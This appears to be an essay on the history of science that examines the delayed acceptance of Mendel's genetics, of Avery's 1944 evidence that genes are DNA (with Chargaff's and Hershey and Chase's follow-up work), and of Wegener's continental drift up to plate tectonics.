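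In *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), the historian Gregory Radick argues that Weldon had a serious alternative to Mendelism, in which the effect of a hereditary unit depends on the other units present and on the environment. He also argues that Weldon's death in 1906, with a book on the subject unfinished, helped the Mendelians to win. Radick and Annie Jamieson taught an experimental university course based on Weldon's ideas, and the students finished it less inclined to believe that genes fix people's traits. The course was small, and it tested teaching, not what would have happened in 1906. Geneticists did later have to restore much of the complexity that Weldon had complained of losing. But in 1902 the Mendelians had the advantage of being able to offer a newcomer an experiment to do next, which Weldon could not.

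### Dating the lag

Specialists in hybrids soon read Mendel's paper. Nägeli had it at the start of 1867, and two other botanists had commented on it in print by 1869. Biologists interested in heredity more generally did not read it until 1900.

Mendel's work lacked a result to connect it to accepted knowledge from 1867 into the late 1890s. On Stent's view, the missing result was the behaviour of chromosomes, and the wait should have ended around 1890. The dates fit better if the wait ended when Correns and the others saw Mendel's ratio in their own plants, since that is what changed between Correns's reading of Mendel's paper in 1896 and his reading of it in 1900.

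Botanists quickly confirmed the ratios in several plants in 1900, and by 1902 Bateson had found them in chickens in England and Lucien Cuénot had found them in mice in France. Mendel's unpublished crosses could have supplied part of this evidence thirty years earlier.

The legend of a thirty-five-year delay leaves out at least fifteen more years after 1900, when everyone concerned had heard of Mendel but acceptance and integration were still under way. These two stages overlapped. Breeders used Mendel's rules almost at once, and Punnett published a short textbook in 1905, while Pearson's school was still objecting. Most geneticists had accepted the theory in its chromosomal form by about 1915, half a century after Mendel's lectures. Students of evolution also needed Fisher's paper, which they did not absorb until around 1930.

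## Avery's evidence that genes are made of DNA, 1944 to 1953

Stent built his account of prematurity around Oswald Avery, a bacteriologist at the hospital of the Rockefeller Institute in New York. Avery studied the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Virulent strains have a capsule of complex sugars that protects them from the body's defences, and they grow in smooth colonies. Bacteriologists classify these strains as types I, II, III and so on, according to the chemistry of the capsule. Strains that have lost the ability to make a capsule grow in rough colonies and rarely cause disease.

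In London in 1928, Fred Griffith injected mice with live rough bacteria descended from type II, along with heat-killed smooth bacteria of type III. Many of the mice died, and their blood contained live smooth bacteria of type III. Something in the dead cells had given the live ones a new kind of capsule, and their descendants kept it. Within a few years others had produced this "transformation" in a test tube, and then with an extract that contained no cells. Griffith had guessed that the active substance was a protein.

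### The transforming substance

Avery spent years purifying the transforming substance with two younger colleagues, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty. Their 1944 paper, *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation of Pneumococcal Types*, describes the method. They grew type III bacteria in up to 75 litres of beef-heart broth at a time and collected them in a steam-driven centrifuge. According to Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*, the centrifuge was an adapted cream separator that leaked a mist of live pneumococci. They killed the cells with heat, extracted them with a bile salt, removed protein with chloroform and digested the capsule sugar with an enzyme. Then they added alcohol drop by drop until the active material came out as fibres that wound round the stirring rod. A full batch yielded 10 to 25 milligrams.

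Avery's team tested the extract by adding it to a rough strain descended from type II. This strain had never regained its capsule by itself, and any capsule it did regain would have been type II, so only the extract could account for a type III capsule. In the best preparation, 0.003 micrograms was enough to transform the bacteria, a concentration they put at one part in 600 million of the culture fluid. The transformed bacteria also made far more of the transforming substance than the team had added.

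Chemical tests for protein were negative, and the test for DNA was strongly positive. The ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus averaged 1.67 in four preparations, close to the 1.69 calculated from the formula for DNA. Since proteins contain a lot of nitrogen and little or no phosphorus, any large amount of protein would have raised the ratio. In a high-speed centrifuge, the transforming activity settled at the same rate as the visible material, which had a molecular weight of roughly 500,000.

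The enzyme tests were better evidence. Trypsin and chymotrypsin, which digest proteins, had no effect on the transforming activity, and neither did an enzyme that digests RNA. Nobody yet had a pure enzyme that digests DNA, so Avery and colleagues tried crude preparations from dog intestine, blood serum and other sources. Only the preparations that broke down known samples of DNA also destroyed the transforming activity. Dog serum lost its ability to do either when heated to 60 °C, and rabbit serum lost both abilities completely at 65 °C. Sodium fluoride also blocked both. A substance other than DNA would be unlikely to behave like DNA in all of these tests.

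Avery and his co-authors were cautious in print. They allowed that a trace of some other substance might be responsible, and they mentioned the idea that the transforming substance was like a gene without endorsing it. If others confirmed the result, they wrote, nucleic acids must have "biological specificity the chemical basis of which is as yet undetermined", where specificity means the ability to produce only one particular effect. Avery had been freer in a letter to his brother in May 1943: "Sounds like a virus—may be a gene." Olby (1974) adds in *The Identity of the Transforming Substance* that the journal's editor cut a quotation speculating that nucleic acids might one day prove more important than proteins.

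### A molecule too simple to be a gene

Most biologists thought DNA could not have any specificity. Phoebus Levene, a chemist who also worked at the Rockefeller, had concluded that it contains equal amounts of four bases: adenine (A), guanine (G), cytosine (C) and thymine (T). Under the tetranucleotide hypothesis, chemists until well into the 1930s generally took the whole molecule to be four units long, one with each base. When they found that it was much longer, many assumed that the same block of four repeated.

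If DNA's four kinds of unit can come in any order, a chain of $n$ units has $4^n$ possible sequences, which is over a million for a chain of ten, but if one fixed block repeats, there is only one sequence, however long the chain. DNA would then be like starch, the same in every organism, and two genes made of it could not differ. The physicist Max Delbrück, who led a group working on bacterial viruses, called DNA "so stupid a substance". Proteins have about twenty kinds of unit and were known to vary enormously, so biologists thought genes were made of protein.

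The evidence that DNA contains equal amounts of the four bases was poor. In *How Genetics Got a Chemical Education*, Chargaff (1979) quotes a statement from Levene's own textbook that no method existed for measuring adenine and guanine in a mixture. Just isolating these two bases took 50 grams of nucleic acid, which at Avery's best yield would have required 150,000 litres of bacterial culture. Even Avery's nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio of 1.69 for pure DNA came from the tetranucleotide formula, though unequal amounts of the bases would not have changed it much.

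Geneticists had other reasons to hesitate. The result concerned one trait in one bacterium, and many geneticists doubted that bacteria had genes. The biologist Julian Huxley had left bacteria out of his 1942 synthesis of genetics and evolution on the grounds that "they have no genes". Showing that DNA transforms pneumococci also didn't prove that genes are made of DNA. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a leading geneticist who visited Avery's laboratory, thought the extract was causing a specific mutation in the recipient's own genes. If so, genes could still be protein. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, suggested in 1946 that pieces of chromosome from the dead bacteria were exchanging parts with those of the live ones. He was close to the truth, but his explanation left open whether genes were DNA or protein, because chromosomes contain both.

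### Traces of protein

Alfred Mirsky, a Rockefeller biochemist who had supplied Avery with DNA for the enzyme tests, became his chief critic. Mirsky agreed that DNA was an essential part of the transforming substance but doubted that it was the only part. Trypsin and chymotrypsin do not digest every protein. Pepsin digests more of them, but it works only in acid, which destroys the transforming activity. Mirsky wrote in 1946, in a passage that Cohen (1974) copied into a letter to him, that the standard colour test could miss 5 per cent of protein and that "pure" DNA might well contain 1 or 2 per cent protein.

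Mirsky's objection was serious because the nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio could not rule out a small amount of protein in Avery's DNA. Protein is about 16 per cent nitrogen, so adding 2 per cent of it to DNA would raise the ratio only from 1.69 to about 1.73. Avery's four preparations varied by more than that, from 1.58 to 1.75. Even 1 per cent protein would have been plenty, since the smallest active dose would then have contained over 300 million molecules of a protein of ordinary size.

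Mirsky also argued his objection inconsistently. Olby notes that in 1946 Mirsky faulted Avery's use of a bile salt because it denatures (unfolds) proteins, but in 1947 he dismissed the enzyme tests because trypsin attacks only denatured proteins. If the bile salt had unfolded the proteins, trypsin should have worked on them. When Mirsky repeated his objection at a symposium in 1947, the French microbiologist André Boivin replied that the burden of proof was now on anyone who believed in an active protein hidden in inactive DNA.

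In 1946 Avery's colleague McCarty purified the enzyme that digests DNA, and minute amounts of it permanently destroyed the transforming activity. The National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery* quotes his later view that this left "not much room" for sceptics. But they could still argue that the active substance was a compound of DNA and protein, which would also stop working if its DNA were destroyed. Rollin Hotchkiss, another Rockefeller scientist, then purified the material much further and by 1949 had put the remaining protein at no more than 0.02 per cent.

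Even that would allow about seven million protein molecules in the smallest active dose, so no purification could have logically ruled out a protein. But purification made the protein theory less and less plausible, since the activity did not fall as the protein disappeared. Mirsky told Cohen in 1973 that he had accepted the conclusion "without reservations" after Hotchkiss's work. If he did, it took him some time, because he was still arguing for a protein impurity or a virus at a meeting in 1950, even though Hotchkiss worked in the same institute.

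### The dispute over neglect

Stent's main evidence that Avery's discovery was premature came from a 1950 symposium marking fifty years since the rediscovery of Mendel's work, where eminent speakers surveyed genetics. Stent found that only one of the 20 essayists gave Avery more than a passing reference, and he doubted that the active substance was pure DNA. Stent does not name him, but the description fits Mirsky. Muller's essay on the nature of the gene mentioned neither Avery nor DNA. Stent considered the case more dramatic than Mendel's because so many people had discussed Avery's result and still could not use it.

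Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge*, reviewed the publications of the period and also concluded that geneticists had under-recognised the work, but he put more weight on how hard the paper was to find. British libraries held 36 copies of the *Journal of Experimental Medicine*, most of them in medical or veterinary libraries. Neither the paper's title nor its summary used the word "gene". McCarty himself wrote an abstract that left out the genetics, so nobody searching the indexes under "heredity" or "mutation" would have found the paper. The annual *Advances in Genetics* did not mention Avery's work until 1955.

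Other evidence in Wyatt's article undermines this explanation. The Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet visited Avery in late 1943 and wrote home that Avery had isolated "a pure gene". Burnet went on to the main American centres of genetics, and Salvador Luria, a member of Delbrück's group, knew of the result before it was published. Muller discussed it in a lecture to the Royal Society in 1945. His silence in 1950 therefore suggests that he could do little with the result, or that Mirsky had made him doubt it, since Olby shows that Muller added Mirsky's doubts to the lecture before publishing it.

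Joshua Lederberg, who had discovered sex in bacteria, objected strongly to the claim of neglect. In *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (1972), he said that people often did not cite Avery because his name was already a household word. When Lederberg and Tatum announced their discovery in 1946, the audience kept asking whether it was just another case of Avery's transformation. Lederberg also quoted the geneticist Sewall Wright, who had written in 1945 that the results suggested "chemical isolation and transfer of a gene". He drafted a reply to Stent's article too, but *Scientific American* did not publish the reply.

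His own career is good evidence for his side. He read Avery's paper as a medical student in 1945 and recorded the "excruciating pleasure" of it in a diary that The Scientist's *'Unlimited in its Implications...'* reproduces. He then tried to transform a mould with DNA. This failed, but the work led him to a method for selecting rare mutants, which he used to find recombination in bacteria. So at least one geneticist built on Avery's work within two years.

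Citations also partly support Lederberg. Stegenga (2011), in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, counts over 300 between 1945 and 1954. The historian Ute Deichmann takes these as proof of "immediate appreciation" in several disciplines, including a recognition that Avery might have isolated a gene. Stegenga disagrees, because many of the citations came from a few people close to the work and many others were vague. One speaker at the 1946 symposium called the active substance a nucleoprotein, and another said it was hard to distinguish from a virus. Even Lederberg wrote in 1956 that it was only "intimately connected with the stuff of heredity".

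Stegenga's argument is stronger. A paper with 300 citations was not overlooked, but scientists can cite a paper without believing its most important implication. Stent claimed only that geneticists could not build on it, which seems true of most of them between 1944 and 1950, although biochemists could.

### Chargaff's measurements

Chargaff was studying fats bound to proteins at Columbia University when somebody told him to read Avery's paper. He recalled that it was at once "obvious to me that I must work on the chemistry of the nucleic acids". He reasoned that if DNA could make one pneumococcus different from another, DNA from different sources must differ chemically, but nobody had a method precise enough to check.

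Chargaff, Ernst Vischer and Charlotte Green began developing a method for measuring the bases in DNA in 1946, and it needed only tiny samples. They broke DNA apart with acid and put a drop of the mixture on filter paper. A solvent moving along the paper carried each of the four bases a different distance, separating them into spots. They then cut out each spot, washed the base from the paper and measured how much ultraviolet light it absorbed. They compared the total amount of the bases with the amount of phosphorus in the DNA, which has one phosphorus atom for each base, and were not satisfied until they could account for 96 to 98 per cent of the bases.

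Under the tetranucleotide hypothesis, the ratios of A to G and of T to C should both be 1. In papers that Chargaff and his colleagues submitted in 1948, the average ratios in cattle DNA were 1.3 and 1.4. The proportions of the bases differed between species but were the same in different tissues of one species. As the method improved, Chargaff noticed that the amount of A was always close to that of T, and the amount of G close to that of C. He hesitated to stress this in his 1950 review and added it only at the proof stage. The regularity later helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out how the bases pair in the double helix.

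Chargaff's measurements are the connecting result in Avery's case. They removed the main reason for thinking that DNA could not carry information. They did not show that the order of the bases carries it, since a longer repeating block could also have unequal amounts of the four. But a geneticist who read Chargaff in 1950 could suppose that two genes differ in the order of their bases, an obvious candidate for the chemical basis that Avery had called "as yet undetermined".

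Avery's paper prompted this work, which counts against Stent's view that the result led nowhere. The result led a chemist directly to the missing step because it clashed with what he had learned about DNA.

### Hershey and Chase

In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, at Cold Spring Harbor, published an experiment on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage consists of little more than DNA and a protein coat, and Hershey and Chase wanted to know which of these enters the bacterium. After a phage attaches to a bacterium, the cell bursts twenty minutes or more later and releases new phages.

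Hershey and Chase labelled the protein of some phages with radioactive sulphur and the DNA of others with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages attach to bacteria, then ran the mixture in a kitchen blender to shake off any phage material still outside the cells. Next they spun it in a centrifuge, so that the bacteria sank and the loose phage material stayed in the liquid. According to Wyatt's summary, about 20 per cent of the protein and 75 per cent of the DNA stayed with the bacteria, most of which survived the blender. The new phages contained less than 1 per cent of the parents' sulphur, but 30 per cent or more of their phosphorus.

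The first pair of numbers is unimpressive by Avery's standards. If a phage is about half protein and half DNA, roughly a fifth of the material left with the cells was protein, whereas Mirsky had suspected only 1 or 2 per cent in Avery's extract. The second pair is stronger, but the label could not detect protein without sulphur, as Hershey and Chase acknowledged. Wyatt was surprised that nobody raised contamination as an objection to their work. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, points out that Hershey did not claim to have shown that genes are DNA. In 1953, after the double helix was published, Hershey argued that DNA was probably not the only carrier of heredity.

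The Hershey-Chase experiment probably had less effect in 1952 than some accounts suggest. Stent called its impact "immediate and dramatic", and many textbooks still present it as the proof that genes are made of DNA. But when Watson read Hershey's account of it to over 400 microbiologists in Oxford that spring, he thought almost none of them were interested. Cobb argues that there was no single moment of acceptance. Avery persuaded some scientists, Hershey and Chase persuaded others, and the rest waited for the double helix.

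Hershey and Chase's 1952 experiment was weaker evidence than Avery's, but it seems to have changed more minds, probably mainly because it came second. Suppose a geneticist in 1944 thought the odds were 100 to 1 against genes being DNA, and judged Avery's results twenty times likelier if they were. He would still be a sceptic, with the odds now 5 to 1 against. A later experiment only a quarter as strong, with results five times likelier if genes were DNA, would bring him to even odds, and he would remember it as the one that changed his mind. These numbers are invented, but the order would matter in the same way with similar ones. Between the two experiments, Chargaff had also made DNA more plausible, and Hotchkiss had used pneumococcal DNA to transfer drug resistance, which showed that transformation could change traits other than the capsule.

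It also helped that the two experiments were open to different errors. A protein might have remained in Avery's DNA through every purification, and some other protein might have entered Hershey's bacteria, but it was unlikely that both experiments would wrongly point to DNA. Stegenga makes this agreement between independent methods central to his explanation.

Hershey and Chase had a different audience, too. By 1952 Delbrück's phage group was influential in the new field of molecular biology, and phages were the organism it studied. René Dubos, a colleague of Avery's, thought that some members of the group had found Avery's chemistry pedestrian. The group did not need to learn how to handle pneumococci, or decide whether bacteria had genes, to understand what it meant if a phage injected its DNA into a cell and left its coat outside. Hershey and Chase also wrote more plainly than Avery, saying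 in their summary that the protein had no function in the phage's growth inside the cell. Timing surely mattered more than style, though, because somebody would have asked about the 20 per cent if Hershey and Chase had published in 1944.

### A partial fit

For geneticists, Avery's discovery fits Stent's criterion fairly well. The missing step was an explanation of how one piece of DNA could differ from another. It came between 1948 and 1950, and confidence that genes are made of DNA grew over the next few years. But Wright connected Avery's result to accepted knowledge by simple steps in 1945, so it is too strong to say that no such steps existed. The obstacle was a definite belief about DNA that contradicted Avery's conclusion, had little evidence behind it and could be tested.

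Stent also gives too little weight to how hard it was to follow up Avery's work, which Hotchkiss told Cohen was one reason for the delay. Of four rough variants that Avery's group had isolated from one culture, only one could be transformed, and the group had to try each batch of serum to find out whether it would work. Boivin reported transformation in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but few people trusted his results. Even with a better theory, a fruit-fly geneticist who fully believed Avery in 1946 would have had no experiment to do on flies.

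Getting the paper read accounted for little of the delay. News of the work spread before publication, and the leading geneticists knew of it by 1946 at the latest, despite the war and the paper's appearance in a medical journal. The wait for a connecting result lasted from 1944 until about 1950. Verification went on at the same time, from McCarty's enzyme in 1946 to Hotchkiss's purifications and his work on drug resistance around 1951. The two overlapped almost completely, so finishing only one sooner would have saved little time.

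Acceptance came mostly between 1952 and the mid-1950s. The double helix sped it up by showing how DNA could be copied and how the order of its bases could be a code, which gave molecular biologists many new problems to work on. They quickly used the result in their research, but it was slow to enter teaching. Chargaff found no mention of Avery in a genetics textbook from 1950, and the Avery in the index of another, from 1953, was a different person. One published in 1958 named neither Avery nor Watson and Crick, and some leading textbooks still described genes as proteins or nucleoproteins in the early 1960s. Stent's eight years, from Avery to Hershey and Chase, therefore cover only about half of the lag.

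## Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

Geologists took much longer to accept continental drift than geneticists took to accept Avery's result. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. He set out the case in a book in 1915. Most geologists rejected the idea for half a century, then accepted it between 1966 and the early 1970s as part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates, 80 to 100 kilometres thick, that carry the continents along at a few centimetres a year. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about how, so it is harder to say whether his critics were at fault.

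### Wegener's evidence

People had noticed long before Wegener that the coastlines of Africa and South America seem to fit together. He added that the rocks match too. Geologists already knew of a very similar sequence of sediments, the Gondwana series, in South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the literature on the case, Wegener showed how closely the South African and Brazilian versions agreed. He compared this to refitting a torn newspaper and checking whether the lines of print run across the tear.

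Africa and South America also shared many fossil plants and animals up to the Cretaceous period, and far fewer afterwards. Stranger evidence came from moraines, the rubble that glaciers leave behind, which showed that ice had covered South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil, India and Australia roughly 300 million years ago. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached across the equator into India while the northern hemisphere was tropical. If they had been together near the South Pole, one ice cap of a believable size would explain the moraines.

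Geologists already had an explanation for the fossils. O'Hara (2018) recounts in *Continental Drift* that geologists working in Africa and India had inferred a former land connection by the 1870s, when it was common to assume that the ocean basins were sunken continents. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess attributed the sinking to contraction. He argued that the Earth shrinks as it cools, and that its crust wrinkles and collapses like the skin of a drying apple.

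Wegener's best argument was that continents cannot sink. Gravity measurements had shown that a shortage of mass beneath a mountain range balances its extra mass, as if the mountains were floating. Geologists call this isostasy. If continents are light rock floating on denser rock, they can't sink to the ocean floor any more than an iceberg can. Wegener also plotted how much of the Earth's surface lies at each height and found two peaks, one for the continents and one for the ocean floor. A single crust that had risen in some places and sunk in others should give only one. The fossils showed that the continents had once been connected, and the gravity measurements showed that the land between them had not sunk, which left the possibility that the continents themselves had moved.

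The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, adds that the theory of contraction was failing for other reasons. Folded rocks in the Alps and the Appalachians implied hundreds of miles of shortening, more than any plausible cooling could produce, and physicists had discovered that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building", which Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, cites as evidence that geologists were ready for a new theory.

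### The case against him

Wegener thought that continents plough through the ocean floor, so he had to explain what pushes them. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* explains that he inferred their direction from the positions of mountain ranges. Ranges such as the Andes and the Rockies stand on the western edges of continents, and the Alps and the Himalayas on the side facing the equator. If mountains form where the leading edge of a continent crumples, the continents must be moving west and towards the equator. Wegener suggested two forces that act in those directions: a slight push away from the poles from the Earth's rotation, and the drag of the tides.

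The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak. A tidal drag strong enough to push the Americas westward and raise their mountains, he argued, would stop the Earth's rotation within a year. A rough calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that crumpling rock takes a pressure of $10^8$ newtons per square metre, about a thousand atmospheres, and that the front of the Americas is 14,000 kilometres long and 35 kilometres deep. The force needed is then about $5\times10^{19}$ newtons. Acting at the Earth's radius $R$ against its angular momentum $L$, this force would stop the rotation in a time

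$$t \approx \frac{L}{FR} \approx \frac{5.9\times10^{33}}{(5\times10^{19})(6.4\times10^{6})} \approx 1.8\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about seven months.

In *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), Xavier Le Pichon, one of the founders of plate tectonics, discusses another objection from Jeffreys, that the ocean floor is too strong for continents to push through. Jeffreys was right about this too. In the modern theory, the ocean floor moves along with the continents, so they don't have to push through it.

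Critics also disputed how well the continents fit together. Schuchert (1928), in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, tried to close the Atlantic and found gaps of up to 1,500 miles. When he joined Newfoundland to Ireland and placed the eastern cape of Brazil in the Bight of Biafra, Central America ended up 1,200 miles from South America. Edward Bullard and his colleagues in Cambridge weakened this objection in 1965, when they fitted the continents by computer, using the edges of the submerged shelves instead of the coastlines. The match was good, although they had to leave out Central America.

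Some of Wegener's dates were also inaccurate. He thought North America and Europe had finally separated in the Quaternary, the last two or three million years. To open even the narrow northern end of the Atlantic in that time, the continents would have had to move apart at about half a metre a year, several times faster than any plates separate today.

Schuchert's paper came out of a symposium on drift that the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held in New York in 1926. *Theory of Continental Drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues, 1928) collected the papers. The volume was less one-sided than its reputation suggests, since it included two notes by Wegener and papers by John Joly and Frank Taylor, who had drift theories of their own. But the critical papers were very hostile. In a passage quoted in *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology?* (Ruse, 1981),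 Rollin Chamberlin called the hypothesis "foot-loose" and complained that it took "considerable liberty with our globe". He also repeated the remark that geologists who believed Wegener would have to forget the last seventy years of geology and start again.

Many historians treat this symposium as the moment when American geologists turned against drift. *American Intransigence* (2007) disagrees, arguing that Americans had discussed the idea extensively before 1926 and that the hostile papers were too weak to justify rejecting every form of it. The second point seems right, because Jeffreys's arithmetic ruled out the forces Wegener proposed and the gaps Schuchert pointed out counted against Wegener's map, but something else might still have moved the continents.

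### Holmes's convection currents

Oreskes calls it false that geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents, though textbooks often say so. She can point to several mechanisms that geologists debated in the 1920s. Daly proposed that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. Joly, an Irish geologist trained as a physicist, thought that radioactive heat builds up until the layer under the continents partly melts, and that even small forces can move the continents while that layer is soft.

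The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern view. A standard argument against moving continents was that earthquake waves travel through the Earth's mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, as if it were solid. Holmes answered that a material can be rigid under a quick shock and still flow under a slow, steady push, as pitch does. Radioactive heat would then drive convection currents in the mantle. He supposed that hot material rises under the mid-ocean ridges, where continents had split, spreads sideways, carrying the continents, and sinks at the ocean deeps. He published this in 1931, and many geologists thought he had found the cause of drift.

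Geologists' opinions hardly changed, however. Holmes had shown that drift was possible, not that it had happened. His theory made predictions about the ocean floor, but in 1931 nobody could date rocks from the bottom of the Atlantic or measure the heat coming out of a ridge, so geologists had no way to test it against the theory of land bridges.

*Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* summarises the historian Rachel Laudan's argument that mechanism had no special importance. Isostasy, like continental drift, conflicted with the idea of a solid Earth, but geologists accepted it because the gravity measurements were overwhelming. A plausible mechanism for drift had not persuaded them by 1931, yet they accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s, when they could describe the motion of the plates precisely but still did not know what force drives them. Laudan may go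 slightly too far, because it did matter that the later theory no longer required continents to plough through rock stronger than themselves. Geologists could accept a theory with an unknown cause more easily than one that contradicted the known strength of rocks.

### Why Americans were more hostile

European geologists were more receptive to continental drift than Americans were. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, attributes the difference largely to American ideas about how to do geology. American geologists admired the "method of multiple working hypotheses", which required them to hold several explanations in mind and weigh the observations against each. Wegener seemed to them to have started with his conclusion and then collected support for it, which they considered bad science and even a little autocratic.

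American scientists also had a version of isostasy that drift seemed to contradict. In the nineteenth century, John Pratt had proposed that mountains float because their rock is lighter than the rock around them, while George Airy had proposed that they float because the crust beneath them is thicker. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie adopted Pratt's model and used it to predict gravity across the United States very accurately. But colliding continents would squeeze and thicken the crust, which fits Airy's model, and the Americans kept Pratt's, which had worked for them.

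Oreskes's remaining reason is uniformitarianism, the principle that geologists should interpret the past using processes they can see today. They inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming, for instance, that tropical latitudes had tropical animals. If continents had moved and rearranged the oceans and their currents, those inferences would be unreliable.

American geologists held the alternative to drift to a lower standard. In 1933 Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow isthmuses like Panama had once linked the continents and later sunk. A thin strip of land was easier to reconcile with isostasy than a lost continent, but the only evidence for these isthmuses was the fossils they were meant to explain. Many American geologists accepted them anyway. When the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a much fuller case for drift in 1937, it had little effect in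 North America, and in 1944 Willis was still calling drift a "fairytale".

Geography probably mattered at least as much as method. Most of the best evidence lay in the southern continents, and NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* points out that few North American geologists worked there. Du Toit could compare the rocks of Africa and South America himself, while a geologist in Chicago had to trust other people's descriptions. Oreskes concludes that "the problem with continental drift was not a lack of evidence". In an earlier paper, from 1988, however, she stressed that the evidence of the 1920s consisted of resemblances between distant places, and that how strong they seemed depended heavily on the observer. She gave this as the reason Americans rejected it. Her earlier explanation is better, because the evidence was plentiful but of a kind that an unconvinced geologist could reasonably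 discount.

### Magnetism in rocks

New evidence came from physics in the 1950s. When lava cools, it becomes weakly magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field. At the magnetic equator the field is level, and it gets steeper towards the poles. If the field has on average resembled that of a bar magnet along the Earth's axis, the angle $I$ between a rock's magnetisation and the horizontal gives the latitude $\lambda$ at which it cooled:

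$$\tan I = 2\tan\lambda$$

A lava flow magnetised at 49 degrees, for example, cooled at about latitude 30, wherever it is now.

Patrick Blackett's group in London used a new, more sensitive magnetometer to find that England had rotated 30 degrees clockwise and moved north. Rocks from India implied that it had travelled 7,000 kilometres northward within the last 80 million years. Keith Runcorn's group, first at Cambridge and then at Newcastle, initially thought that the poles had moved and the continents had not. To test this, they plotted the apparent path of the north pole from European rocks and from North American rocks. The two paths had similar shapes but lay consistently apart. Since the Earth has only one north pole, at least one continent must have moved relative to the other. Closing the Atlantic, as Wegener had suggested, brought the paths together, and Runcorn came to accept that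 the continents had moved.

Most geologists did not accept Runcorn's magnetic evidence for continental drift. Few of them understood the method, and the specialists disagreed among themselves, so it was easy to wait. The geophysicist Dan McKenzie later defended their caution. The conclusion depended on untested assumptions about the ancient magnetic field, and magnetism gives latitude but not longitude. McKenzie thought that long chains of reasoning in the earth sciences are rarely correct because too many steps can go wrong. This is a fair defence of doubt, but the agreement between Runcorn's polar wander paths and Wegener's map should have impressed people more than it did, because the two men had used different evidence.

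### Sea-floor spreading

Meanwhile the US Navy was paying oceanographers to survey the sea floor for military purposes. They found that the mid-ocean ridges form a single system some 60,000 kilometres long, with many earthquakes and unusually high heat flow. They found no sediment older than the middle of the Cretaceous, which was odd if the oceans were as old as the Earth.

Harry Hess, a geologist at Princeton, explained these findings in a paper that he circulated in 1960 and published in 1962. He suggested that new sea floor forms at the ridges, moves away on both sides and sinks back into the mantle at the ocean trenches. This resembled Holmes's theory. Although Hess now had data from the sea floor to support it, he still called the paper "an essay in geopoetry".

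In 1963 Fred Vine, a graduate student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews found a way to test Hess's theory. Geophysicists had recently established that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, which would make a compass needle point south. Ships towing magnetometers had also recorded puzzling stripes on the sea floor, magnetised alternately in normal and reverse directions. Vine and Matthews saw that the theory would explain the stripes. If new rock forms at a ridge and records the field as it cools, each reversal should leave a boundary on both sides of the ridge, and the two boundaries should move steadily apart.

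The stripes also give the speed. The last reversal took place about 780,000 years ago. If its boundary lies 15.6 kilometres from the crest of a ridge, the sea floor on that side has moved at

$$\frac{15{,}600\ \text{m}}{780{,}000\ \text{years}} = 0.02\ \text{m per year},$$

or 2 centimetres a year, and the two sides are separating at 4. The theory then predicts where the other boundaries should be. A reversal 2.58 million years old, for instance, should appear about 52 kilometres from the crest on each side. At 4 centimetres a year, an ocean 5,000 kilometres wide takes 125 million years to open. For the South Atlantic that puts the beginning in the Cretaceous, which is when Wegener thought Africa and South America began to separate.

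Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea as Vine and Matthews at about the same time, but both *Nature* and the *Journal of Geophysical Research* rejected it. According to Ruse, Morley was told that it was "more suitable for discussion at a cocktail party". The rejections were unfair to Morley but probably delayed geology very little, since *Nature* published Vine and Matthews's version the same year.

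Vine and Matthews did not persuade many people until 1966, when Walter Pitman at the Lamont observatory near New York analysed magnetic profiles across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge. In one profile, called Eltanin 19 after the ship that recorded it, the pattern on one side of the ridge nearly mirrored the pattern on the other. One of Pitman's colleagues at first thought the symmetry too perfect and blamed electrical currents in the mantle. The profile overwhelmed the audience at the American Geophysical Union's meeting that April. The sequence of magnetic stripes also matched the magnetic reversals that other researchers had found in dated lavas on land and in cores of deep-sea sediment. People who believed in fixed continents had no reason to expect these three separate records to agree.

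Another test also supported sea-floor spreading. Mid-ocean ridges are broken into offset segments, with fractures running between them. If the fractures had torn one continuous ridge apart, the two sides of each fracture should slip in the direction of the offset. J. Tuzo Wilson, a Canadian geophysicist, pointed out in 1965 that if the sea floor is spreading from each segment, they should slip the opposite way. Lynn Sykes checked earthquake records and reported in November 1966 that they slip in the direction Wilson had predicted.

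None of this ruled out a rival theory that the Earth is expanding, which also predicts new crust at the ridges. But seismologists soon traced slabs of old sea floor sinking beneath the trenches, which the expansion theory does not require. The theory also had few supporters in those years, and they were not very active.

### Who changed their minds, and when

Geologists' views on drift changed quickly. In November 1966 supporters and opponents met at a private symposium in New York, which Eos describes as crucial. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reprints an April 1967 report that geologists were split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet consider it proof. In 1967 and 1968 McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, independently showed how to describe drift as rigid plates turning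 on a sphere. Lipps (1993), in *Darwin-L Message Log 3:17 (November 1993)*, recalls that in about 1972 a student collected papers with "plate tectonics" in the title and found a handful from 1968 and several hundred from 1969. This count is informal and recalled from memory, but the physicist James Trefil also says the whole change took less than five years.

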